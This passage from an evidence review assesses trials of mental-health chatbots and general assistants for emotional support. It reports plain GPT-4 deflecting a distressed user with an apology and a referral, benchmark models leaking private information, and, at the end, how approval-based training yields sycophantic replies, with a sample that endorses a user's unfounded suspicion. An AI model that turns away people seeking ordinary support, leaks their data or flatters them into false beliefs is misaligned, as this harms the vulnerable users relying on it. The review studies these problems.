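Limbic tested its app, Limbic Care, against a tougher control, a PDF workbook with the same CBT lessons and exercises, so any difference would come from the way the app delivered them. The company recruited 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It assigned 322 to the app and 218 to the workbook for six weeks, and paid them for answering surveys but not for using either one. The researchers dropped twelve people in the workbook group from the analysis because they had used the app.

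| Average over six weeks | Limbic Care | PDF workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 score | 2.97 | 2.81 |
| Fall in GAD-7 score | 2.70 | 3.46 |

The app group spent almost four times as long on the material but did not recover any faster. The workbook group's anxiety fell more, but this is probably not a real advantage, since that group started out more anxious and the difference was not significant once the researchers adjusted for this. The app could still have a small benefit that the trial did not detect, but a rough calculation from the averages and their spread suggests that for depression it is unlikely to be much more than one point on the PHQ-9.

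The workbook group's depression scores fell by almost three points, although its members spent only 16 minutes with the PDF over six weeks. Natural recovery and regression to the mean are more likely explanations than the workbook, and they would have lowered the app group's scores by about the same amount. The app group spent about four times as long on its treatment as the workbook group, but that was still only an hour in six weeks, compared with about six hours in total for Therabot's users, and may have been too little to make a difference.

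In the app group, 82% used the open chat at least once, but only 30% finished a guided session, the structured part of the app where Limbic's clinical layer is most active. People who completed more guided sessions had larger falls in anxiety, and Limbic's researchers concluded that personalised sessions improve outcomes. But participants chose whether to do these sessions, and someone motivated enough to finish several might have improved with the workbook too. When the researchers compared people who had finished at least one guided session with people who had read a fair amount of the workbook, they found no significant difference in anxiety or depression. The app users did better only on a scale of work and social functioning.

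The trial found the app about as safe as a workbook. About 37% of the app group and 38% of the workbook group reported an adverse event, which could be anything from a fall to stress at work. The researchers found no serious event directly caused by either product.

Data from ordinary use have the same problem with self-selection. In *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users*, Wolfe, Su and colleagues (2026) sorted people who had used Ash by their pattern of use. Just over half were early dropouts, and 1.6% were "power users". In a subset of 23,813 people whose PHQ-9 scores were predicted by a model, depression fell more in heavier users (*d* was 0.54 for power users and 0.13 for early dropouts). Only 298 users filled in the questionnaire at both the start and three weeks. The result is consistent with a dose-response relationship, in which more of a treatment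 does more good, but it could also arise because people who are starting to feel better have more energy for an app. Wolfe and colleagues warn against using the number of sessions as the main measure of engagement.

Newer randomised studies have often measured use and safety rather than recovery. *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot with 42 people in its main analysis, compared three ways of practising mindfulness for 30 days. People using the generative DBT programme met the target of four practices in 71% of weeks, compared with 53% for a web version and 42% for a simpler chatbot, so a chat format did not by itself make people practise more often. These differences are uncertain because each group had only 13 to 15 people, and the researchers did not treat them as evidence of clinical benefit. Woebot's maker also ran a randomised trial of its generative version, which Campellone, Flom and colleagues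 describe in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* as an exploratory study of safety and user experience. Kuta and colleagues did measure depression and anxiety, in a trial that included a ChatGPT group.

### Ash without a control group

Slingshot's pilot of Ash had no control group. The first version of the paper covered 305 users over ten weeks. The revised version, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers 299 users, with follow-up to 12 months. Depression (*d* = 0.93) and anxiety (*d* = 0.79) had both fallen after ten weeks, and the improvements lasted to a year.

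Ash's effect sizes look better than Therabot's, but they compare the same people before and after using the chatbot, while Therabot's compare people who had the chatbot with people who didn't. Ash's results therefore include natural recovery and regression to the mean. If Hull and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of the starting scores, a *d* of 0.93 is a fall of about 4.6 points on the PHQ-9, from an average of 15.5. The average score in Therabot's waitlist group, which seems to have started at about the same level, fell by 4.2 points in eight weeks with no chatbot. Ash may have helped, but the pilot can't separate its effect from what would have happened anyway.

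Users also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Hull and colleagues sorted them by how their symptoms and social lives changed together, and 57% fell into a group they call non-responders. Another 37% improved, and 6% improved quickly. By the second half of the year, the median user was sending no messages. People whose improvement lasted after they stopped using Ash may have learned something durable from it, or their depression may have lifted on its own.

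Selection probably inflates the results too. Hull and colleagues started with 1,808 user records and excluded 563 as possibly fraudulent. Many others declined or did not meet the clinical criteria. The final sample included only people who completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so it leaves out anyone who tried Ash, disliked it and never came back. Ash may also have changed. The revised paper gives the training data as more than 900,000 hours of transcripts, while the earlier version gave more than 100,000. If Slingshot retrained Ash during the study, some participants used more than one model.

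Van Swearingen and colleagues measured daily life rather than symptoms, which suits the many people who use such apps without having a disorder. Among 1,284 new users of Ash, average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10 in four weeks, sleep quality rose from 4.38 to 5.02, and the number of days per week people left home rose from 4.8 to 5.1. These changes are small (*d* between 0.14 and 0.26), and each outcome was measured with a single question. There was again no control group, and the analysis included only people who answered the week-four questionnaire. They were active on a median of 19 days out of 28, compared with 11 in a random sample of users who were still opening the app in week four.

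The study is more useful as a check for harm. One worry about chatbots is that they flatter people into an inflated view of themselves, so the study measured how strongly users agreed that they had special abilities that others lack. The average answer did not change, which is mildly reassuring, although an average over 1,284 people could easily miss a few who got much worse.

### What the 16 per cent figure counts

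According to Suhas and colleagues, a 2025 review by Hua and colleagues found that only 16% of studies of chatbots based on language models tested clinical efficacy, compared with 50% of studies of scripted chatbots. Elsewhere in the paper, Suhas and colleagues describe the 16% less precisely, as the share of chatbot interventions based on language models that have undergone rigorous efficacy testing.

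About one in six studies of these chatbots had tested efficacy by the time Hua and colleagues' data end, which appears to be 2024. This figure counts studies rather than products, so it can't be read as the share of chatbots on the market with good evidence behind them, which could be far lower. If a team publishes nine papers on how its chatbot works and one trial, only 10% of the studies test efficacy, even though the only product involved has had a trial. The figure also doesn't show how many of the tests found a benefit. Part of the drop from 50% to 16% is normal for a young technology, since engineers publish prototypes before anyone runs a trial. If the data do stop in 2024, they also leave out Therabot and everything after it.

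The same paper includes a separate 16% figure, from a review by Gaus and colleagues. This is the share of studies of client-facing systems that screened the model's output for harmful or counter-therapeutic replies. Only 18% had a procedure for detecting acute risks such as self-harm. Gaus and colleagues also scored the studies against 12 criteria for responsible evaluation. The studies met an average of 1.3 criteria, and a third met none.

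### Who took part and who paid

All of these trials excluded many of the people who most need help. According to its registry entry, the Therabot trial excluded people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Hull and colleagues excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. The Limbic trial excluded heavy drinkers, frequent drug users, people already in therapy and anyone who reported being at risk of harming themselves or others. These precautions are reasonable when nobody knows whether a product is safe. But in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, about half of the people who used AI for support had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, so the trial results may not apply to many actual users. They apply even less to teenagers, because the Therabot, Limbic Care and Ash pilot studies admitted only adults.

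The participants were not typical of adults in general either. About 60% of those in the Therabot trial had at least a bachelor's degree, and 82% of those in the Ash pilot were women. Around 27% of Therabot's sample were receiving other treatment during the trial, including some who were receiving both medication and psychotherapy. Random assignment should spread these people evenly between the groups, but it can't show how well Therabot works for someone who has no other care.

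Dartmouth College funded the Therabot trial, so no company had a financial stake in the result, though the researchers were testing a system they had built. Limbic paid for its own trial, and the researchers it employed held shares in the company. Everyone listed as an author on the generative Woebot trial worked for Woebot Health. Slingshot helped fund the Ash pilot. Three of the pilot's five authors are current or former employees, a fourth holds advisor shares, and the fifth has received a research grant from the company. Company funding doesn't make a result false, and Limbic did publish the finding that its app failed to beat a PDF. But funding affects which results get emphasized, as when Limbic's researchers put the threefold rise in engagement first.

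Clinical Trials Finder lists a follow-on trial, now recruiting, that will test a version of Therabot in adults who have both cannabis use disorder and moderate to severe depression or anxiety. People at moderate or high risk of suicide, or with current psychosis, may again be ineligible.

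## Trials that compare the two directly

Few trials have compared a purpose-built chatbot directly with a general assistant. Trials against a waitlist or a workbook can't show whether someone would do better with a purpose-built chatbot than with ChatGPT, which many people already have on their phones. At least three randomised trials have made this comparison and measured symptoms afterwards, and a fourth had clinicians rate single therapy sessions.

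These trials tested different kinds of specialisation. In one, the two chatbots differed only by a set of instructions. In another, the specialised chatbot ran on a model built for counselling. One approach might help even if the other doesn't, so the trials may not support a single conclusion.

### ChatMind and ChatGPT

Kuta and colleagues tested ChatMind, the app that uses prompts to guide people through solution-focused brief therapy. They randomly assigned 147 adults to ChatMind (44 people), ChatGPT (60) or no chatbot (43) for three weeks. Both chatbot groups were supposed to hold three conversations a week. ChatMind's users followed its structured sessions, while ChatGPT's users were told to talk for at least ten minutes about whatever was bothering them, as if to an AI therapy chatbot.

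Compared with having no chatbot, PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind (*d* = 0.47) and by 2.47 points more with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.44). The difference between the two chatbots was about 0.2 points, or a *d* of 0.03 in ChatMind's favour. It is tempting to conclude that they work equally well, but the trial was too small to establish that. With groups of 44 and 60, the rough 95% margin of error around *d* is

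$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{44} + \frac{1}{60}} \approx 0.39$$

The true difference could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 in ChatGPT's favour to 0.42 in ChatMind's. Kuta and colleagues' full statistical model gives a slightly wider interval, from ChatMind being 2.2 points worse than ChatGPT on the PHQ-9 to 2.6 points better. An advantage of 2.6 points would be about as large as ChatGPT's whole estimated benefit over no chatbot, so the therapy structure may add nothing or may roughly double the benefit.

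The researchers had not designed the trial to detect a small difference. They based their sample size on a trial of therapy delivered by people and assumed a very large effect (*d* = 1.24), for which 16 people per group would be enough. Many participants also dropped out, and only 28 ChatMind users and 36 ChatGPT users completed the final questionnaire. The margin of error based on them alone would be about 0.49. The paper's dropout figures also conflict, since its participant table lists 29 of the 44 ChatMind users as dropouts.

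The benefit of either chatbot is uncertain too. Neither significantly improved anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire. Both PHQ-9 differences were smaller than 3.3 points, which Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest clinically meaningful change. The comparison between ChatGPT and no chatbot was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for multiple testing.

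ChatGPT users seem to have kept to the schedule better, with 38 people completing all nine conversations, compared with 17 in the ChatMind group. But the researchers could see when someone started a ChatMind session, whereas ChatGPT users only had to confirm each week that they had done the task, so overreporting may explain some of the gap. ChatMind also required a promo code, a small obstacle unrelated to therapy.

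The first author had worked for the company that owns ChatMind, and the researchers recruited some participants through another of that company's apps. Any bias from these ties would probably favour ChatMind, so it is unlikely to explain why the trial did not find ChatMind better.

### The same model with and without instructions

An earlier trial found a large difference between GPT-4 with and without instructions to be a supportive listener. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025) recruited 60 Afghan women with moderate to poor well-being. In January 2024, one group of 20 chatted with GPT-4 for an hour, another 20 did the same with the instructed version, and the remaining 20 went on a waitlist. The instructions were to use simple language, avoid judging or pushing the user, and not prompt her to recall traumatic memories.

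The researchers measured symptoms with the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale, which runs from 0 to 42. A week after the chat, average scores had fallen by 2.60 points in the supportive listener group but risen by 3.15 in the plain GPT-4 group and by 1.65 in the waitlist group.

Two sample replies suggest why. When a user wrote that she felt depressed, plain GPT-4 apologised, said it was "unable to provide the help that you need", and suggested she talk to a professional or someone she trusted. The supportive listener also recommended a professional, but it first acknowledged how she felt and then offered to keep talking. Afghanistan had about 0.3 psychologists per 100,000 people in 2016, so many of these women could not have followed the advice to see a professional.

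Each group had only 20 people, who chatted for a single hour, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The plain GPT-4 group also started 2.3 points lower than the supportive listener group, so regression to the mean may have widened the gap. But instructions plausibly matter a great deal when a model would otherwise turn people away. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, the ordinary ChatGPT was a later model and its users were told to treat it as a therapist, so ChatMind's prompts had less to improve.

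### Nancy and ChatGPT

The largest of the three symptom trials gives the best evidence that a specialised chatbot can reduce symptoms more than ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues (August 2026) randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults whose scores indicated at least mild depression or anxiety to the specialised chatbot Nancy, ChatGPT, an educational e-book or a waitlist for 28 days. PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 2.13 points more with Nancy than with ChatGPT (95% interval 0.59 to 3.66; *d* = 0.44), and GAD-7 anxiety scores fell by 1.58 points more.

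This is compatible with the ChatMind result, because a 2.13-point advantage is within the interval that Kuta and colleagues found. The results could differ by chance alone. Nancy may also have a real advantage, because it runs on a model specific to counselling, while ChatMind relies on prompts.

Zhu and colleagues compare Nancy with each of the other groups, and subtracting one difference from another shows how the other groups compared with the waitlist. For example, Nancy beat the waitlist by 2.95 PHQ-9 points and beat ChatGPT by 2.13, so ChatGPT beat the waitlist by 0.82.

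| Group | PHQ-9 compared with waitlist | GAD-7 compared with waitlist |
|---|---|---|
| Nancy | 2.95 points better | 1.90 points better |
| ChatGPT | 0.82 points better | 0.32 points better |
| E-book | 2.86 points worse | 1.45 points worse |

ChatGPT had little effect in this trial. Its estimated effect on depression was 0.82 points, and the published intervals imply a margin of about 1.5 points either way, so it may not have helped at all. Kuta and colleagues' estimate was three times as large, perhaps because they gave people a schedule and told them how to use ChatGPT. The difference could also be due to the language, the version of ChatGPT or chance.

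The e-book result is much stranger, because people who received the educational e-book ended up scoring almost three points higher for depression than people who received nothing. By the same rough calculation, the true gap is probably between 1.4 and 4.3 points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. It also conflicts with the Limbic Care trial, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, in which the workbook group improved about as much as the app group.

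An e-book could in principle make people worse, because reading about symptoms may lead them to notice more of their own, and those who hoped for a chatbot may feel let down. People on a waitlist may at least have something to look forward to. Uneven dropout could also distort the averages, because the researchers had to estimate missing scores, although an analysis limited to people who followed the protocol gave consistent results. A data-handling error is also possible.

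Nancy's advantage over the e-book on the PHQ-9 was very large for a four-week programme (*d* = 1.10), yet the groups did not differ significantly in positive or negative affect, meaning how often people felt good or bad emotions. These results are also hard to reconcile, because low mood and loss of pleasure are the first two symptoms on the PHQ-9, and a change that large should normally show up in affect as well.

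The comparison between Nancy and ChatGPT doesn't use the e-book group's scores, so none of this directly undermines it. But something other than therapy seems to have changed that group's scores by nearly three points, more than the 2.13 points separating the two chatbots. If disappointment caused the change, the ChatGPT group may have been disappointed as well. Unless the researchers disguised the two chatbots, one group knew it had a new counselling program while the other knew it had a product anyone can download. Nancy's advantage is promising, but it needs a replication in which participants can't tell which chatbot they have.

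### Limbic's layer and the same models without it

Rollwage and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of specialisation, because they tested the same language models with and without a clinical layer made by Limbic. For their study, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, they recruited 227 people with concerns such as low mood or worry, none of whom reported being at risk of harming themselves. Each had one live, unscripted session with a standalone model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), with one of those models inside Limbic's layer, or with a licensed CBT therapist.

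Twenty-two clinicians then rated anonymised transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which measures how competently a therapist conducted a session. Innolitics reports average scores of 4.5 with the layer and 3.2 without it. The standard version of the scale has 11 items scored from 0 to 6, and trainers often treat a total of 40, or about 3.6 per item, as competent. If these averages are per item, the layer raised the models' scores from somewhat below that level to well above it.

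In head-to-head comparisons, the clinicians preferred the layered version on all seven criteria, including whether they would trust it with their own patients. This is good evidence that Limbic's layer helps the model deliver better CBT. The result is partly expected, because the layer chooses its techniques with a decision tree based on a CBT manual, and the CTRS measures how well someone delivers CBT. A standalone model that offered warm, sensible advice without setting an agenda or examining the user's thoughts would score lower, whether or not the user needed CBT.

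The layered models also outscored the human therapists in the CBT sessions. About three-quarters of the models' sessions passed a mark that only the top tenth of human sessions reached. But according to Emora Health's summary for parents, there were only six therapists, and they conducted every session by text. Six people can't represent a profession, and typing removes the voice and body language that therapists usually rely on.

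The raters may not have been able to tell reliably which transcripts came from a machine. Kuta and colleagues cite a study in which therapists correctly identified whether a transcript came from a human or an AI only 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

### Why the figures on recovery don't show cause

Rollwage and colleagues also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of Limbic's app. Most users were members of the public in North America. The rest were patients in NHS Talking Therapies, the English health service's programme for anxiety and depression, who used the app alongside treatment from a person. Over about ten weeks, 52% of those with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less.

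Exposure depended largely on whether users chose structured sessions over open chat, so this comparison has the same self-selection problem as the data on heavy users of Ash. Suppose the layer had no effect at all, and that 60% of highly motivated users recover anyway, compared with 25% of the rest. If motivated users made up 77% of the high-exposure group and 23% of the low-exposure group, the recovery rates would be

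$$0.77 \times 60\% + 0.23 \times 25\% \approx 52\%$$

$$0.23 \times 60\% + 0.77 \times 25\% \approx 33\%$$

These match the observed rates, even though the layer has no effect in the example. An imbalance that large may be unrealistic, and part of the difference could be a real benefit. But patients with a good human therapist may also get more encouragement to do their exercises, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

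More conversations make the estimate of the 19-point gap more precise, but they don't change the kinds of people in each group.

Another weakness is that a language model assigned the CTRS scores for ordinary use, because almost 20,000 transcripts were too many for clinicians to read. The researchers checked the model against transcripts from the trial, and clinicians also scored 128 transcripts from ordinary use. This is a reasonable way to monitor quality on a large scale, but the scores only measure how the conversations went. They can't show that the layer caused the difference in recovery.

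### Session quality, preference and recovery

These studies measure three things that people often confuse. Session quality is how well a conversation meets a professional standard. User preference is how much people like the chatbot or feel understood by it. Recovery is whether their symptoms go away. A user might enjoy an hour of sympathetic agreement that an expert would rate poorly and that leaves them just as depressed. Another might dislike being asked to test a painful belief but feel better a month later.

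The three measures often gave different results in the trials. Nancy's users had lower depression scores than ChatGPT's, but the two chatbots received almost equal ratings for empathy (35.5 and 34.9). Usage was also similar, with a median of about 17 turns per day of use for Nancy and 16 for ChatGPT. If Nancy did work better, users' sense of being understood doesn't explain why. In the study by Rollwage and colleagues, clinicians rated the layered models above the human therapists, but users' ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

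Limbic's own research provides the clearest reason not to use session quality as a substitute for measuring recovery. The layer greatly improved CTRS scores, but the Limbic Care app, which uses it, didn't reduce depression or anxiety more than a PDF did. This may be because most of the app's users never finished a guided session. Competent technique may also matter less than CBT trainers believe, at least for people with milder problems.

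Sahab and colleagues found more agreement between the measures. Women in the supportive listener group had better symptom scores and rated the chatbot's responses as more empathic (12.0, compared with 7.4 for plain GPT-4). The two versions scored almost the same on a separate scale for how well the chatbot seemed to understand them. Offering comfort may have helped these women, or those who felt better a week later may have had an easier conversation to begin with.

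### When general models outscore specialised ones

Tests of written replies often favour the general models. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, compared six general models with six specialised ones on eight aspects of trustworthiness, from clinical knowledge to privacy. The general models did much better on most of the tests of knowledge and conversation. Some of the results were:

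| Test | General models | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health questions from a medical licensing exam | GPT-5.1: 87.7%; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 81.7% | PsycoLLM: 37.3%; MentalLLaMA: 24.7% |
| Emotional support, out of 5 | GPT-5.1: 4.95; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 4.59 | Simpsybot: 3.39; SoulChat2: 3.14 |
| Counselling, out of 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2: 0.965; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 0.947 | PsycoLLM: 0.724; MentalLLaMA: 0.710 |

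MentalLLaMA's exam score is close to what guessing would produce on four-option questions. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the emotional support replies, and it may favour text that resembles its own. This could have helped GPT-5.1, which comes from the same company. The gap is even wider on the exam, though, which has fixed answers.

The specialised models did better on some tests. As Xiong and colleagues added typing errors and other noise to users' messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotional support score fell from 4.59 to 1.92, while the specialised models' scores generally fell more gradually. On one set of privacy tests, general models leaked private information in more than half of their replies and specialised models in more than 40%, both far too often for a counsellor.

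These results don't show that training a model on therapy makes it worse, because the specialised models were mostly older or smaller than their competitors. Size matters a great deal. Meditron3-70B, for example, recognised crises much better than Meditron3-8B, which has about a ninth as many parameters. A fair test compares the same model before and after training. Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026) did this in *CARE*, using open models and about 800 highly rated crisis chats each in Hebrew and Arabic. After training, the models' suggested replies were closer to the human counsellors' in meaning and in the kind of support offered. This is evidence that training can change a model in the intended way, though matching a counsellor doesn't necessarily help the person.

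The age of the models being compared may also explain some of the conflict between other studies. In *Reasoning Over Recall* (2026), three students rated two general models as more empathic than two models trained for mental health. By contrast, *BiGraph-Diffuse* (2026) presents a new specialised model that three licensed psychologists rated above GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. It averaged 0.83 out of 1 across 100 dialogues, while the general models each scored about 0.74 or 0.75. On safety and boundaries it was barely ahead of GPT-4o, by 0.928 to 0.924. The specialised model's developers ran the test, and both general models were old by September 2026.

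Older ratings of ChatGPT are even less useful as a guide to current models. The American Psychiatric Association describes a survey in which 29% of respondents rated human therapists as highly effective, while fewer than 10% rated ChatGPT that way. ChatGPT came across as rigid and impersonal, which was a fair criticism of an early model.

### Model versions and the trial still missing

Newer models have replaced every general model that these studies identify by version. Kuta and colleagues' participants mostly used GPT-4o, but were switched to the smaller GPT-4o-mini when they reached their message limit. Sahab and colleagues tested GPT-4, as did Rollwage and colleagues. The strongest general models in Xiong and colleagues' benchmark were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhu and colleagues' abstract refers only to "ChatGPT", a name that covers many models.

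Better general models could shrink the advantage of a purpose-built system. A newer model might set an agenda and question a user's beliefs without an added layer, or it might not turn a distressed person away as GPT-4 did. Purpose-built systems can also adopt newer models, but they may not get the full benefit. Innolitics points out that a layer that tightly controls a model's replies also limits what a more capable model can add. Limbic's layer made four models of varying quality perform alike, which helps when a supplier retires one of them but could limit the gains if the next one is much better.

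*K-Bench* (2026) runs 33 models through the same 200 simulated high-risk conversations, first with an instruction to be a helpful assistant and, where applicable, again with an instruction to be a warm source of emotional support. Only the instruction changes between a model's two runs, so researchers can attribute a difference in scores to it. They can also easily repeat the test whenever a new model comes out. The test can't replace a trial, however, because simulated patients can't show whether real ones would recover.

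A better trial would put a current general model and its specialised version behind the same app, with the same name and schedule, so that participants couldn't tell which they had. It would measure symptoms for several months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a modest benefit (*d* = 0.2), it would need about 390 people in each group at the end. If people dropped out as often as in Kuta and colleagues' trial, the researchers would have to enrol about 630 per group, more than ten times as many as used ChatGPT in that study.

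## General assistants in everyday emotional support

Most people who talk to ChatGPT about a bad day or a family quarrel are not patients, and the conversation is not treatment. Symptom questionnaires measure its effect poorly, since someone who starts with a PHQ-9 score of 3 has almost no room to improve. It matters more whether the conversation helps beyond that evening, and whether it brings the person closer to other people or takes their place. Several large randomised trials have tested for these effects since 2025, mostly with models that developers have since replaced.

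### Benefits in the moment

People tend to feel better after talking to a chatbot. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people were happier after brief chatbot conversations on emotional topics than after journaling for the same amount of time. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that companion apps eased loneliness. Chatbots can also give good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the top-voted replies on Reddit. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) describes Reddit users who rehearse difficult conversations with a chatbot, which may make it easier to have those conversations with a person.

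The benefit depends partly on wanting a chatbot. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather describe a recent emotional experience to a chatbot or to a stranger, then assigned them to one or the other regardless of their answer. The main analysis covered 944 people. Those who wanted the chatbot and got it rated the five-minute conversation much higher than people rated conversations with strangers. Those who wanted a person and got the chatbot found it no more empathic or enjoyable than a stranger, although they were somewhat more satisfied. A language model scored the chatbot's replies as about equally empathic in both groups. The study compared the chatbot only with untrained strangers, and a good friend is likely to offer better support than a stranger.

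Over a longer period, texting even a stranger may reduce loneliness more than texting a chatbot. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, compared the two over repeated daily conversations. Texting a peer reduced first-year students' loneliness more than texting the chatbot did, although the chatbot appeared to ease negative mood, according to the University of British Columbia's announcement, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The researchers suspect that people need to give support as well as receive it.

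### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known longer trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The 981 adults in the trial agreed to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

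Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and people also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, and the time of year could explain both.

The differences between the groups were small. People assigned to discuss personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Fang and colleagues adjusted these comparisons for minutes of use. This adjustment is questionable because the assigned topic itself affected how long people talked (5.1 minutes a day for personal topics and 6.0 for topics people chose themselves).

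Shi and colleagues used the same trial to examine whether people would choose to talk about personal issues with a chatbot, a human or both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is good evidence that personal conversations with a chatbot make people want more of them. That isn't necessarily bad, since someone who expected a chatbot to be useless and got sensible advice has a reason to change their mind. The fall in the share who would choose a human is more worrying, but it is a stated preference, and the trial didn't measure whether people called their friends less often. The trial also enrolled 2,539 people but ended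 with 981, after the researchers dropped many who skipped the daily task, so the results leave out many people who may not have liked it.

### Personal advice and later well-being

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, led a trial with a better comparison group. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. The control group discussed hobbies, which provided the same attention and novelty without personal advice.

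Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even among those with very serious problems, 62% had. But the people who had discussed a problem had no better well-being than the hobby group. Immediately after the conversation, their well-being had been slightly worse, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant than thinking about a hobby. About 6–8% of people in every group went from below to above the cut-off on a short depression or anxiety questionnaire, so the advice did not seem to harm an unusual number of people.

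Talking through a problem once was no better for general well-being than a chat about hobbies. Everyone talked to the chatbot, so both conversations may have helped, or neither. Career advice might also take longer than three weeks to improve well-being. The safety result applies to GPT-4o with an extra filter that blocked replies it classified as harmful. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Two of the ten researchers have ties to Limbic, which sells a purpose-built alternative.

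A longer trial found something similar. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 every weekday for four weeks, either about emotional topics or about politics. Those who discussed their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people in a separate study who had only one conversation, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same, so emotional conversations may have taken time that could have been better spent. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomise people between the two studies.

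### Heavy use and loneliness

The heaviest users in the OpenAI and MIT trial ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use than other participants, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their scores at the start. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so these results do not establish that it caused the worse outcomes. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, would probably become lonelier and also spend more time talking to the chatbot, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not remove this effect. Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the maximum was under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

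Observational studies suggest that social use of chatbots may increase loneliness and that loneliness may also increase chatbot use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. More social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. People who felt less connected, on a broader measure of social connection, went on to use chatbots more. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), sustained companionship with chatbots on Character.AI predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being about a year later, but only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey. A study described in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) found lower well-being among people with few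 social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions, though their well-being may have been lower before they started.

The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment in which people stopped using AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the websites in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the study ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The effect is small. A difference of 0.10 means that the average person in the 14-day group was less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group.

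Some of it may come from expectations, since participants knew which group they were in. But people who simply wanted to please the researchers would probably have reported better moods too, and the trial found no significant change in mood or general well-being. Dropout was 14% in the 14-day group and 26% in the control group, although a reanalysis that allowed for this difference gave similar results.

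Zhao and colleagues' trial provides less evidence about emotional support than its title suggests, because about 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. ChatGPT may therefore make people lonelier by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone else, even if they never confide in it. The effect on loneliness was no larger for people who used ChatGPT more each day, which is hard to reconcile with loneliness simply rising with each extra minute of use. It was larger for people who had held their accounts longer.

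### How training on approval produces sycophancy

A sycophantic reply agrees or flatters when that does the user no good. Suppose a woman writes that she is cutting off her flatmate, who did not invite her to a birthday dinner and has obviously been pretending to like her. A sycophantic reply might be: "That's so hurtful. You're right to cut her off. You deserve people who value you." A more helpful one might be: "That's so hurtful, especially when you live together. Could it have been a family dinner? It may be worth asking her before you decide." Both replies comfort her, but the first also treats her guess about the flatmate as a fact, although the model has only her account.

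No developer has to want the first reply. Ordinary training on approval can produce it:

1. The model writes two replies to the same message.
2. A user or paid rater picks the one they prefer, usually without knowing how things turned out.
3. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices.
4. They adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher with the reward model.
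5. If agreeable replies win slightly more often, the reward model learns to value agreement itself, and the chatbot learns to agree even when the user is wrong.

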